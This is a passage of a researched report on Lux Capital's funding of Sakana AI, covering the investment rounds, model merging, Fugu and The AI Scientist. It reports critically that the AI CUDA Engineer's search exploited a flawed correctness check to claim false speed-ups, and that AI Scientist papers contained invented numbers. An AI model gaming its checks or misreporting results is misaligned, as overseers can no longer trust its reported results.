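# Lux Capital's backing of Sakana AI in Tokyo

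## Lux Capital, Sakana AI and the money raised since 2024

Lux Capital is a US venture capital firm that focuses on science-based fields such as aerospace, biology and AI. It manages about $7 billion, according to *Grace Isford*, the firm's profile of one of its partners. It invested early in Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing AI models, the video-generation company Runway, and MosaicML, a model-training company that the data firm Databricks later bought.

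In January 2024 Lux led the first funding round of Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo with a team of nine and no product to sell. Lux bet that ideas from evolution and collective intelligence would compete with ever larger models, and that Japan would become a centre of AI. Because Lux owns part of Sakana, its public arguments for these bets also promote its own investment. They are worth checking for that reason, but the conflict of interest is not enough to dismiss them.

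A foundation model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the network does. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training later adapts an existing model to a language, task or style of behaviour. Sakana AI (2026) built its Namazu model by post-training open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and build on, for Japanese language, culture and business. Other companies had already paid for the pre-training.

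By early 2024, the leading laboratories' main strategy was scaling, which means improving models by adding parameters, data and computing power. *Our Investment in Japan’s Sakana AI*, Lux Capital's announcement of the deal, put the cost of training such models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company with $30 million could not have afforded this even if its founders had wanted to do it.

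### The founders

David Ha, the chief executive, studied engineering science in Toronto and traded derivatives at Goldman Sachs in Japan, where he became a managing director. In 2012 he began posting AI projects on an anonymous blog. Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups, hired him in 2016, and he went on to lead its research team in Tokyo. One of his projects there, EvoJAX, let researchers run evolutionary algorithms on neural networks at scale, which is close to what Sakana later set out to do. He was also head of research at Stability AI, an image-generation company.

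Llion Jones, the chief technology officer, joined Google in 2011 and moved to Tokyo in 2020. He and seven co-authors wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design used in ChatGPT and most language models since. Tong reported for Reuters, in *Top ex-Google researchers raise $30 million for Tokyo-based AI lab*, that all eight had left Google by the time of the seed round and that venture investors had put millions into their new companies, including Character.AI and Cohere.

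Ren Ito, the one Sakana founder who is not a researcher, spent 15 years as a Japanese diplomat and wrote speeches for Prime Minister Shinzo Abe. He then ran the European arm of the online marketplace Mercari and was chief operating officer of Stability AI. He is now Sakana's chairman, and since 27 November 2026 he has also headed Sakana Defense, a subsidiary for military and intelligence work.

Sakana AI gives July 2023 as its founding date, but it told a committee of Japan's economy ministry in a slide presentation that work began with its three founders in December 2023 (METI, 2025). By that account, the company had been active for about a month when Lux announced its investment.

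### The seed round, January 2024

A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. The lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms and puts in a large part of the money, and the others invest on the same terms.

Accounts differ on who led the $30 million round. Sakana AI wrote that Lux led it "with strong backing from Khosla Ventures", another Silicon Valley firm and an early investor in OpenAI. Lux and Tong gave the same account. But Nunwick (2024), in *Former Google researchers raise $30m for Japan’s only Silicon Valley backed startup*, and The Decoder named Lux and Khosla as joint leaders. Sakana AI and Lux were both parties to the deal and agree with each other, so their account is the better one. Khosla's part was evidently large enough for reporters to read it as a joint lead.

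The other investors included three Japanese groups, NTT, KDDI and Sony, and smaller venture firms from Japan and the US. Lux also described KDDI and Sony as "anchor customers". Jeff Dean, who leads AI work at Google, invested his own money, as did the chief executives of Hugging Face and Scale AI. Sakana believed it was the first AI startup founded in Japan to win top Silicon Valley backers at the seed stage. Crichton (2024) called the deal "one of our largest investments ever in the Asia Pacific" in *Why Tokyo’s Sakana AI is pioneering a new vanguard*, an episode of Lux's own podcast.

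### The Series A, September 2024

Sakana's Series A came only eight months after its seed round. Lux led again, this time with Khosla and New Enterprise Associates (NEA), a third US venture firm. Gunderson Dettmer (2024), the law firm that acted for the lead investors, reported a total of $100 million in a notice of 4 September. Less than two weeks later, an update to Sakana AI's *Announcing Our Series A* put the total at about $200 million.

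Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, also invested, and agreed to work with Sakana on research, data centres in Japan and building a local AI community. The long list of Japanese investors was newer, and included the country's three largest banking groups (MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho), NEC, Fujitsu, Itochu, Nomura, the airline ANA and several insurers. Brown's *Sakana AI*, a research note for the investment firm Contrary, put the valuation at $1.5 billion, which made Sakana a "unicorn", a private company worth more than $1 billion, within 14 months of its founding.

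### The Series B, November 2025 to April 2026

Sakana announced a Series B of 20 billion yen ($135 million) in November 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Sakana AI lands $135M on $2.635B valuation* (2025) reported a valuation of 400 billion yen ($2.635 billion), while Firstpost's *Japan's Sakana AI raises $135 mn fund at $2.5 bn valuation* reported $2.5 billion. Both are right, because investors valued Sakana at $2.5 billion before the round, and the post-money valuation of $2.635 billion includes the $135 million they put in.

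More investors followed, with Google joining in January 2026, Citigroup in February and Mitsubishi Electric in March, according to Brown. When Sakana AI updated its announcement on 9 April 2026, the Series B had grown to 32 billion yen ($200 million), the post-money valuation to about 432 billion yen ($2.7 billion), and the company's total funding to about 66 billion yen ($412 million).

Sakana's valuation rose from 400 to 432 billion yen without investors thinking the company was worth more. Excluding the $200 million of new money, the later valuation of $2.7 billion comes to $2.5 billion, the same price as the previous November. The rest of the increase comes from the exchange rate, since Sakana converted the later figures at 160 yen to the dollar and the earlier ones imply a rate nearer 150. The larger increase came between the Series A and the Series B. Chiang's *Sakana AI tops Japan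 startup valuations* describes the valuation as having doubled, though in dollars it rose by about three-quarters, from $1.5 billion to $2.635 billion.

Lux invested again in Sakana's Series B but no longer led. Sakana named twenty investors in the round, with MUFG first and Lux well down the list, and did not name a leader.

### Who owns Sakana now

The US venture firms that dominated the seed round have stayed, and NEA, Khosla and Lux all invested again. They have been joined by companies that want more from Sakana than a financial return. MUFG bought shares in 2024 and in May 2025 signed a multi-year agreement for Sakana to build AI for the bank. Citi's investment, which Sakana AI described as the bank's first strategic one in a Japanese company, came with plans for joint work in financial services. Google also invested, and under the accompanying partnership Sakana AI uses Gemini and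 Gemma models in its own products, gives Google feedback on the models, and sells systems that run on Google's platform to banks and government bodies. Brown suggests that Google sees Sakana less as a rival than as a way to distribute its models in Japan.

The most unusual investor on the list is In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology that American intelligence agencies may want to use. Sakana described it in its Japanese announcement as a strategic investment body of the US government, and Chiang calls it "CIA-linked". The investment fits Sakana's plan, stated in the same announcement, to expand from finance into defence, intelligence and manufacturing.

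Neither Lux nor Sakana has announced how much Lux invested or what share it holds. Only the totals of the rounds are known, and they are not enough to estimate Lux's stake reliably. Each round creates new shares, which reduces the percentage held by any investor who does not buy enough of them, and it is not known how many Lux bought. There is also no sign that Lux has a board seat. Isford's profile lists none at Sakana, and nobody from Lux appears among the leaders on Sakana's website.

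### What the valuation is worth as evidence

The investors in the Series B paid $200 million for roughly 7 percent of the company. The $2.7 billion valuation comes from applying that price to the whole company, including the 93 percent they did not buy. It is still some evidence of what Sakana is worth, because experienced investors, some of whom had worked with Sakana for a year or more and could ask to see its accounts, risked their money at that price.

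The valuation is still weak evidence about the business. Buyers in such rounds usually get preferred shares, which are paid out first if the company sells for little, so their price overstates what ordinary shares are worth. A bank that wants custom software, or a technology company that wants a sales channel, may also be paying as much for the relationship as for the shares. Market mood affects the price too. The Japan Times (2025) described the November deal as coming amid "AI-mania" in the markets and growing doubt about whether AI would earn enough to justify the capital invested in it.

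Sakana's sales are hard to judge. Brown cites one estimate of $30 million for 2025 but marks it as unverified. If it is right, investors valued the company at about 90 times its annual revenue. At the time, Sakana had done custom work for large clients but had not yet released the products it now sells. According to Sakana AI's *Taking Japan-Born AI Products to the World* (2026), the chatbot Sakana Chat, the research agent Marlin, the multi-model system Fugu and a translation product all came out in 2026, and the team that sells them started in earnest only that September. The valuation therefore reflects what investors expected of Sakana in late 2025 and doesn't show whether its technical approach works. A profit for Lux wouldn't show that either, since a company can do well by competently selling other people's models.

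### The reported share listing

Lux's gain so far is on paper. It could turn its holding into cash by selling its shares, or if Sakana is sold or goes public through an initial public offering (IPO). According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 Sakana AI 最早 2027 秋 IPO*, a summary for the Chinese site DoNews, Nikkei Asia reported on 9 November 2026 that Sakana might list as early as autumn 2027 and had appointed Goldman Sachs to advise it. The money would go to developing models, hiring and sales. The next day Jiji Press (2026), in *Sakana AI Eyeing Japan, U.S. IPO in Autumn 2027*, cited informed sources as saying that preparations had begun and that the company was considering exchanges in Japan and the US.

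According to the reports, Sakana could list at a higher valuation than Mercari, Ito's former employer, which then had a market value of about 680 billion yen. That would be more than 50% above Sakana's April valuation. 王 (2026), in *靠中国模型起家，日本AI独角兽谋划上市？*, relayed the comparison with some scepticism and cited Japanese readers who doubted that Sakana's sales and profits could support even its existing valuation.

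Sakana answered on X that it had no IPO plans in the near term and that its priority was still to build a national AI champion for Japan. This does not rule out a listing in autumn 2027, which was about a year away and which a company can fairly say is not near term. The reply, as 王 reports it, also does not address the Goldman Sachs appointment. Sakana does have the staff for a listing. Its chief financial officer, Ai Fujiki, spent about ten years at Goldman Sachs working on mergers and fundraising before joining in July 2025. If the listing goes ahead, Sakana will have to publish audited accounts, which will replace the unverified estimates of its revenue.

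## Evolution and model merging as an alternative to larger models

Lux Capital bet that the large AI laboratories were competing over an old idea. In *Sakana AI Raises 30M Seed Funding to Pursue Nature-Inspired AI*, McKay quoted Lux co-founder Josh Wolfe as saying that everyone in AI was "chasing yesterday's transformer architectures" and pushing scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's errors fall as developers scale it up. Lux accepted that scaling had produced extraordinary progress, but argued that the next advance would come from research into more efficient models, not from processing power and parameters alone.

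Grace Isford, who led the deal for Lux with Brandon Reeves, went further in Lux Capital's *How an anonymous blog during the neural network winter*, a podcast episode from early 2024. She described small models that would work together to achieve the same result as one giant model, more simply and efficiently and without hundreds of millions of dollars of computing power. The claim that something cheaper can match scaling is much bolder than the fairly safe claim that scaling needs help, and Sakana's results can test it.

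David Ha bases his own argument on scarcity. He said on the podcast that if Sakana had spent its whole $30 million on a three-year contract for computing power, its researchers would have spent their time working out how to use it all. Instead, he bought a few workstations with two graphics chips each and told the researchers to experiment on those. In a talk that Sakana AI published in November 2026, he said that biological intelligence arose from scarcity, because evolution favours whatever does more with less. He recalled an old experiment in which a program designed both the body and the neural network of a walking robot. The program produced a small robot that walked like an insect when he made it minimise size and energy use, but a giant with no brain that fell towards the goal when he removed those limits.

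The robot story supports a narrower point than Ha draws from it, because he limited the robot but not the computing power he used to design it. Evolution, too, may have produced economical brains, but it took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. Scarcity may well push researchers towards new ideas, which is a good reason to ration graphics chips in a small laboratory, but it doesn't follow that capable models are cheap to make.

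Ha also argues that foundation models are among the fastest-depreciating assets in history. If he is right, a company with little money has good reason to use other people's models and let their developers bear the loss.

The opposing view is that general ability, which lets one model write, code and answer questions in many fields, has come mainly from scale. Sakana largely accepts this about the past in its own publications. Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025) write in *Wider or Deeper?* that language models have traditionally improved through larger training runs, and *Sakana Fugu*, a June 2026 product announcement, attributes recent progress largely to "brute-force scale". On the opposing view, a company that merges existing models is reusing ability that others paid to create, and will always depend on someone continuing to pay for it.

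### How Evolutionary Model Merge works

Sakana's first major research result came two months after the seed round and concerned model merging, which combines the weights or layers of existing models into a new model with little or no further training. Hobbyists were already merging image generators and language models, choosing the proportions largely by intuition, and their merged models had come to dominate a popular leaderboard for open models. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) used evolutionary search to choose the proportions instead. The search generates many variants, keeps those that score best on a test, and varies them again.

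The method starts with a base model and several specialists, which other developers made by training the base further on Japanese, say, or mathematics. Subtracting the base's weights from a specialist's weights leaves only what the extra training changed. The merged model is the base plus a share, λ, of each specialist's changes:

merged = base + λ₁(specialist₁ − base) + λ₂(specialist₂ − base)

Suppose a model had only two weights. The base model is (1.0, 2.0), the Japanese specialist (1.4, 2.0) and the maths specialist (1.0, 2.6). The Japanese training changed the weights by (0.4, 0) and the maths training by (0, 0.6). With shares of 0.5 and 0.8, the merged model gets half of the first change, (0.2, 0), and four-fifths of the second, (0, 0.48). Adding both to the base gives (1.2, 2.48).

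Here the two specialists changed different weights. Real specialists have billions of weights and often change the same ones, sometimes in opposite directions, so Akiba and colleagues combined two existing techniques to reduce this interference. DARE discards a random portion of each specialist's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it discards three-quarters of the changes, it multiplies the rest by four. TIES removes the smallest changes, finds whether the specialists' overall change to each weight is up or down, and combines only the changes in that direction. Each specialist then has two settings, its share and its density, which is the proportion of its changes that are kept.

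For the main experiment there were three specialists and so six settings. The search ran as follows:

1. Set everything to 0.5 and draw a small group of variants at random around that point.
2. Build a merged model from each variant and have it answer 1,069 maths problems in Japanese.
3. Move towards the settings that scored best, adjust how widely to search, and draw a new group.
4. After 1,000 trials, keep the model with the highest score.

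That comes to about a million answered problems, which takes a fair amount of computing but no training. The best settings would also have been hard to guess. The three shares were similar and added up to nearly 2, so these settings amplified the specialists' changes, whereas a plain average would have diluted them. They also kept a much larger proportion of the Japanese model's changes than of the others'.

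A second form of the method keeps the models' weights unchanged and changes the route that data takes. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and the search looks for a path that uses some layers from one model and some from another. With two 32-layer models and 60 steps, there are 65⁶⁰ possible paths, a number with 109 digits. Akiba and colleagues reduced this number by laying out all 64 layers in order, repeating the sequence three times, and letting the search switch each of the 192 positions on or off. Because a layer may then receive data unlike any it received in training, the search also sets a scaling factor for each jump between layers. Without those factors, performance fell by more than 20 percent.

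### The Japanese maths test

The test consisted of 250 school-level maths problems in Japanese. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. These were the scores Akiba and colleagues reported in 2024:

| Model | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (common base) | 7 billion | 2.0% |
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese parent) | 7 billion | 9.6% |
| WizardMath (maths parent) | 7 billion | 18.4% |
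| Abel (maths parent) | 7 billion | 30.0% |
| Merged by weights | 7 billion | 52.0% |
| Merged by layers | 10 billion | 36.4% |
| Merged by both methods | 10 billion | 55.2% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 18.0% |
| Japanese StableLM | 70 billion | 17.2% |
| Swallow (Japanese) | 70 billion | 13.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | not given | 50.4% |
| GPT-4 | not given | 78.8% |

This was a striking result for its time, because a model that nobody had trained as a whole beat models ten times its size and solved some problems that all three parents had failed. The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter models somewhat favours the merged model, though, because those were general models and two of its parents were maths specialists. Much of the gain came from combining two existing abilities, since the Japanese parent was weak at maths and the maths parents were weak at Japanese. The lead over GPT-3.5 may be due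 to chance, as a score near 50% on 250 problems has a margin of error of about six points. GPT-4, the strongest large model in the comparison, scored far higher.

Akiba and colleagues also tested how much the search contributed. Merging the same parents by the same technique with standard settings gave 35.2%, so the search added about 17 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 1,069 problems reached at most 43.2% and often damaged the model's general Japanese. In a separate experiment, adding eight irrelevant models to the mix cut the score from 50.0% to 40.8%, so someone still had to choose sensible parents.

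The advance by Akiba and colleagues was to automate the choice of merge. Evolution is one of several ways to do that, and the search may not need to be evolutionary. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls their work a landmark. But it also reports that Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past trials to pick the next one, finds competitive merges with far fewer trials, especially when the search covers only the mixing shares.

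Merging weights has a stricter limit, because it would not have worked if the three parent models had not all come from Mistral 7B. Two models trained separately from random starting points can learn the same skill but store it in quite different places. Weight number 5,000 might then have one role in the first model and an unrelated role in the second, so mixing their weights produces nonsense. Models that share a recent ancestor mostly keep its arrangement, so their changes can be added together. Routing data through layers avoids this restriction, but on its own it improved performance much less.

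### When a search exploits its test

A search that tries 1,000 models and keeps the best will find some that score well by luck or because they happen to suit that particular test. This is overfitting, and the usual protection is to search on one set of problems and report results on another. Akiba and colleagues kept their 250 test problems out of the search. They also avoided a large public set of training problems, because the maths parent models had already learned from it and their scores on it would have meant little. The search and test problems came from the same collection, so the result is better evidence about problems of that type than about mathematics in general.

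Sakana was less careful with the AI CUDA Engineer, which it announced in February 2025. The system used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's arithmetic on Nvidia chips. Sakana claimed these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Outsiders who tried the code found that some of the gains were false, and that one kernel with a large claimed speed-up was slower than the original. A flaw in the evaluation code had let kernels pass the correctness check without doing the full computation. Within days Sakana acknowledged the error, apologised, and said it would strengthen the evaluation and revise its paper.

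The error matters beyond that one system because much of Sakana's research has the same structure. Evolutionary search improves whatever the test measures, and a more extensive search is more likely to find a gap between the test and the real goal, so surprisingly good results from this method need outside checking more than most.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from May 2025, applies evolutionary search to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and repair software. The agent proposes changes to its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of working versions to build on. Its score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Jürgen Schmidhuber, now Sakana's chief scientific adviser, had the idea of a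 program that rewrites itself once it can prove that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proof, and Ha presents it as a practical version of Schmidhuber's idea.

These gains are large and required no training. The language model stayed the same while the code around it improved, such as the tools for viewing and editing files. The experiment is good evidence that developers had left some of the model's ability unused. It doesn't show how far an agent built on a weak model could improve.

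### From merging models to directing them

By 2025 many of the strongest models were closed, so Sakana could send them questions but could not merge them without access to their weights. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* described the response as moving from "mixing to create" to "mixing to use". The new method, AB-MCTS, has several models search for an answer together.

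The search builds a tree of attempted answers. At each step it can generate a new answer or improve an existing one, and it also selects which model to use. It estimates each option's likely score and how uncertain that estimate is, then draws a random value from each estimate and follows the highest. This means it tries promising options most often but still tries uncertain ones. One model can also build on another's failed attempt. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used a wrong answer from o4-mini to reach the right one.

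Sakana AI tested this in mid-2025 on 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, with up to 250 model calls per puzzle. Asking o4-mini repeatedly solved 23%. AB-MCTS with o4-mini alone solved 27.5%, and adding the two other models raised this to just over 30%. The gain from adding those models, which is the test of collective intelligence, was only a few puzzles. These figures count a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right. Under the benchmark's usual rule, which allows two final answers, the combined system scored 19.2%. Single models have since scored far higher than any of these results.

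Sakana applied the same idea in Fugu, a product it released in June 2026. A customer sends a request as if to one model, and Fugu passes the work to others. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the standard version picks one model at each step, using a small network that Sakana trained partly by evolutionary search. Fugu Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, it sets a task, assigns a model and decides which earlier results that model may see. Sakana AI calls the system a "macro-level analogue of model merging" because it combines what models do without changing their weights.

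At launch, it directed models including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fugu Ultra beat all three on most of the benchmarks Sakana reported. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 73.7, against 69.2 for Opus 4.8, the best of the three. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it led by only 50.0 to 49.8. The standard version scored 59.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, about ten points below Opus 4.8, even though it could have chosen that model every time. Most of the rivals' scores came from their own developers, who may have used different test set-ups, so small differences mean little.

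Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* reported that Fugu Ultra scored 54.2 on SWE-Bench Pro in the April beta, against 53.4 for Opus 4.6, then the best outside model listed. By June, Fugu Ultra had gained 19.5 points and the best outside model 15.8. Sakana's method widened its lead, but most of the improvement matched progress that Anthropic had made and paid for. Sakana presents this dependence as an advantage, since Fugu improves whenever its suppliers' models do.

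Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) reports the latest results, from September 2026. Fugu Ultra v2 had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, one of which was Sakana's own. On Chartography, a test of reading visual data, it scored 48.3 against 29.5 for Anthropic's Fable 5. It did this without Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra among the models it directs, which is the best evidence so far that a well-coordinated group of models can beat a stronger single model. Fugu Max is designed to be cheap, and its output costs 40 to 60 percent less than that of three models in its price range.

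It is harder to say which outside models Fugu depends on now. Sakana AI describes a replaceable pool of "open and specialized models" and names Nvidia's Nemotron family among those in Fugu Max, but it has not published the full list for either new version. According to its product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, the choice of models for each request is proprietary, and customers cannot exclude models from Ultra or Max. They can exclude models from standard Fugu, whose price until January 2027 is the rate for the most expensive outside model involved. Being able to swap suppliers protects Sakana if one withdraws, but it would help much less if several did so at once.

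### How much scale these results needed

All of these systems depended on scale. The Japanese parent in the 2024 experiment came from a model trained on 100 billion words and word fragments of Japanese text, which Akiba and colleagues thought would have taken more than 10,000 hours of graphics-chip time. That was in addition to the computing power used to train Mistral 7B. AB-MCTS and Fugu rely on far more expensive models, and AB-MCTS also uses extra computing power on every question, making up to 250 calls where a user would normally make one. The work also relied on existing architectures. The models Sakana merged were all transformers, and Fugu's results rest on conventional language models too. Sakana is studying alternatives, including a brain-inspired design called the Continuous Thought Machine.

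Lux's written claim, that progress would need more than processing power and parameters, has held up well. Search and coordination produced gains that the original developers had missed, at a cost a small company could afford. Isford's bolder claim, that small cooperating models would match the giants' models without the same spending, remains unproven. Fugu Ultra v2 comes closest, but without a list of its models, nobody outside Sakana can tell how small or cheap they are. A fair test would compare the total cost of training every model in the group with that of the single model the group beats.

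A business may not need to pay for training large models if another company does. Ha's point about depreciation favours renting the newest models over owning last year's, as long as the owners keep offering good terms. Sakana no longer relies on renting alone. In October 2026 it announced that it would also pre-train its own language models, starting with a small one.

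## The AI Scientist and the dispute over what it can do

Sakana plans to use The AI Scientist, its system that proposes, runs, writes up and reviews machine-learning research, to run a loop of self-improvement that refines the models Sakana will pre-train. David Ha described the plan at a symposium in October 2026, according to Sakana AI. Version 1 of the system appeared in August 2024 and version 2 in spring 2025, and the journal *Nature* published an account of both in March 2026. Sakana and outside evaluators disagree about how good the system's research is.

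### From idea to finished paper

The *Nature* article, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), describes a system that relies on language models trained by other companies. Sakana contributed the procedure that directs the models. Six of the article's eight authors are Sakana employees or consultants.

A user names an area of machine learning. A language model proposes ideas, each with a reason for pursuing it and a plan for testing it, and stores them in an archive. It then produces variations on the stored ideas, much as an evolutionary search does. The system searches for each idea in Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards any that are too similar to published work. Next it runs the experiments, keeps notes on the results, and fills in a conference paper template section by section. It spends up to 20 rounds searching for papers to cite.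 Finally, the Automated Reviewer scores the paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

The two versions differ mainly in how they experiment. Version 1 needs a person to write a working program first, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. It then plans up to five experiments and runs them in sequence, editing the program each time and retrying up to four times if it crashes. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the preprint that introduced version 2, describes these experiments as often short-sighted.

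Version 2 writes its own starting code and searches a tree of experiments. Each point on the tree holds a plan, a program, its results and its charts. The system extends several points at once, repairing programs that crashed and improving ones that worked, while a second model checks the charts for errors such as missing labels. The search has four stages, and the best experiment from each becomes the start of the next:

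1. Build a prototype that runs.
2. Tune its settings until training settles down and the code works on at least two datasets.
3. Carry out the main experiments until the computing budget runs out.
4. Run ablation tests, which remove parts of the method to see what each contributes.

Version 2 also repeats experiments from different random starting points, so a paper can report the average result and the spread. Producing one paper takes from several hours to about 15 hours.

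### The workshop experiment

The best evidence for the system is a blind test. In 2025 the team submitted three papers written by version 2 to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading conference in the field. The workshop, called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, covers deep learning ideas that failed in instructive ways. Its reviewers knew that an AI had written some of the 43 submissions, but not which ones.

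One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. It tested whether an extra penalty during training would help a neural network combine simple arithmetic rules, and found that it did not. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, because the field had no rules yet for publishing such work. The other two papers fell short of acceptance.

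The team didn't edit the papers, but it did select them. At each stage it kept the most promising outputs, checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and implemented the idea, and that the formatting was sound. The three submissions came from 161 ideas, 30 attempted experiments and 37 finished write-ups. Lu and colleagues reply that the same three papers would have existed without this filtering, only at greater total cost. That is true, but someone would still have had to find them among the others. The success rate of one in three applies only to papers that people selected, and the rate for the system's whole output would be lower.

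The workshop was also less selective than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions against 32%. The team itself judged one of the papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. When the team examined the code behind the accepted paper, it found that about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data, which makes the paper's accuracy figures unreliable. Reviewers who read only the paper could hardly have noticed this. The Decoder's *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal* pointed out a more visible mistake. The accepted paper credited the LSTM, a well-known network design, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow, but Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, now Sakana's adviser, had published it in 1997.

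Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that acceptance would be weak evidence even for a flawless paper. They cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent the same papers to two committees. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. They add that a developer can submit many cheap papers and report only the acceptances. Sakana instead reported all three results and used no other venue, but three papers are too few to establish a success rate.

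### Testing the Automated Reviewer

Lu and colleagues also argue that the system will improve as language models do. When they ran it with models released over several years, the newer models produced papers that scored higher. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Sakana AI calls this "a clear scaling law", although it plots scores against dates, not model size or computing power. If the trend is real, much of the credit belongs to the companies that trained the models, as it did with Fugu. Scores also rose when the system was given more experiments per paper.

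The scores all come from the Automated Reviewer, so the trend is only as reliable as the reviewer. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to review a paper five times and combine the reviews into a decision. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's actual decisions. They used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, which measured how often two committees agreed, as a human benchmark.

| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 |
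|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Rejected papers it wrongly accepts | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it wrongly rejects | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one on papers the conference accepted and one on papers it rejected. The Automated Reviewer matches people on this measure, and Sakana bases its claim that the system is as reliable as they are on that result. But the average doesn't show that human committees reject many good papers, while the Automated Reviewer accepts many bad ones. Its plain accuracy on the older papers is 0.65, the same as a reviewer would get by rejecting everything.

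If 35 of 100 papers are good, about the proportion the conference accepted in the older sample, the rates in the table imply that the Automated Reviewer would accept 83% of the good papers, or 29, and 45% of the 65 bad ones, or another 29. Half of the roughly 58 papers it accepted would be bad. A human committee with the error rates in the table would accept about 28 papers, of which 11 would be bad.

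"Good" here means only that the conference accepted the paper, and conferences are inconsistent. The human figures also come from a different set of papers, as Lu and colleagues point out. The reviewer's leniency depends partly on its instructions. In a smaller test, the team told it to reject when unsure, and wrongful acceptances fell from 45% to 18% while wrongful rejections rose from 15% to 41%. Even the lenient version could be a useful first filter, although its approval is little evidence of a paper's quality. Of the same 100 papers, it would reject about 42, and only six of those would be good.

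Leniency alone would not create the upward trend, because it would raise the scores of old and new models alike. A more serious possibility is that newer models write more polished papers and the reviewer gives them higher scores for it. The reviewer is given only the finished paper, not the code or experiment logs. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites audits in which automated reviewers inflated the scores of papers written by language models. Each point on the chart is also based on only three or six papers. Newer models do write better code, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the scores cannot show how much.

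### What outside evaluators found

The most detailed criticism comes from Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They ran version 1 with GPT-4o and asked it to make a film-recommendation program use less energy. They supplied two ideas that were already known, and the system added ten. It marked all twelve as novel, including micro-batching, an established way of feeding training data to a model in small portions. The researchers blame the literature check, which matched keywords without comparing the ideas.

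Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. One that ran was designed to compare four values of a setting but used the same value throughout. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper presented its method as a success partly because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although the method also used more memory.

But Beel and colleagues were also impressed. The seven papers cost $42 in model fees, or $6 each, and the team thought Sakana's figure of about $15 per paper was realistic for more complex work. Each paper took about 3.5 hours of human effort, not counting installation, and they estimated that an undergraduate would need at least 20 hours. They compared the results to the work of a student rushing to meet a deadline, and thought an instructor who did not check the code might pass it.

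*AI Scientist in Practice*, a student replication by Papoyan, reported similar results. It was done at the University of Siegen, where two of the three evaluators work. Three of eight experiments failed, the system marked four of five familiar ideas as new, and a paper cost about €9. Papoyan used the same model and film ratings, so the replication confirms the earlier findings but does not show that they hold in other fields.

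The evaluation also shows that the Automated Reviewer's verdicts depend heavily on the underlying model. With GPT-4o, it rejected nine of the ten human-written papers that Beel and colleagues gave it, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. With o4-mini, it tends to accept too many papers.

Version 2 removes some of the causes of these faults. It needs no human-written template, can fetch further datasets, and repeats its experiments. But Lu and colleagues still list naive ideas, incorrect implementations, weak methods and inaccurate citations among its common failures, and acknowledge that it can write a paper without noticing that someone has already explored the idea. Beel and colleagues measured their failure rates on version 1, but most of the kinds of failure they found remain.

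*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of the AI Scientist among six research systems. Each system worked from research briefs based on eight award-winning conference papers. Automated reviewers unconnected with Sakana accepted 10 of the 37 papers that were long enough to review, but none from version 2. Gaddipati and colleagues attribute version 2's result mainly to its writing. Human experts then read the accepted papers and reported invented or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations, which is further reason to distrust automated approval.

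Gaddipati and colleagues ran version 2 on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, whereas the system in *Nature* uses the stronger o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 for ideas and code. If newer models improve the papers as much as Sakana believes, the test understates what version 2 can do now. Other teams' systems had uneven results in the same period. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to produce a paper automatically. Three failed, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a conference that required an AI as first author.

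### Peer review and unsupervised code

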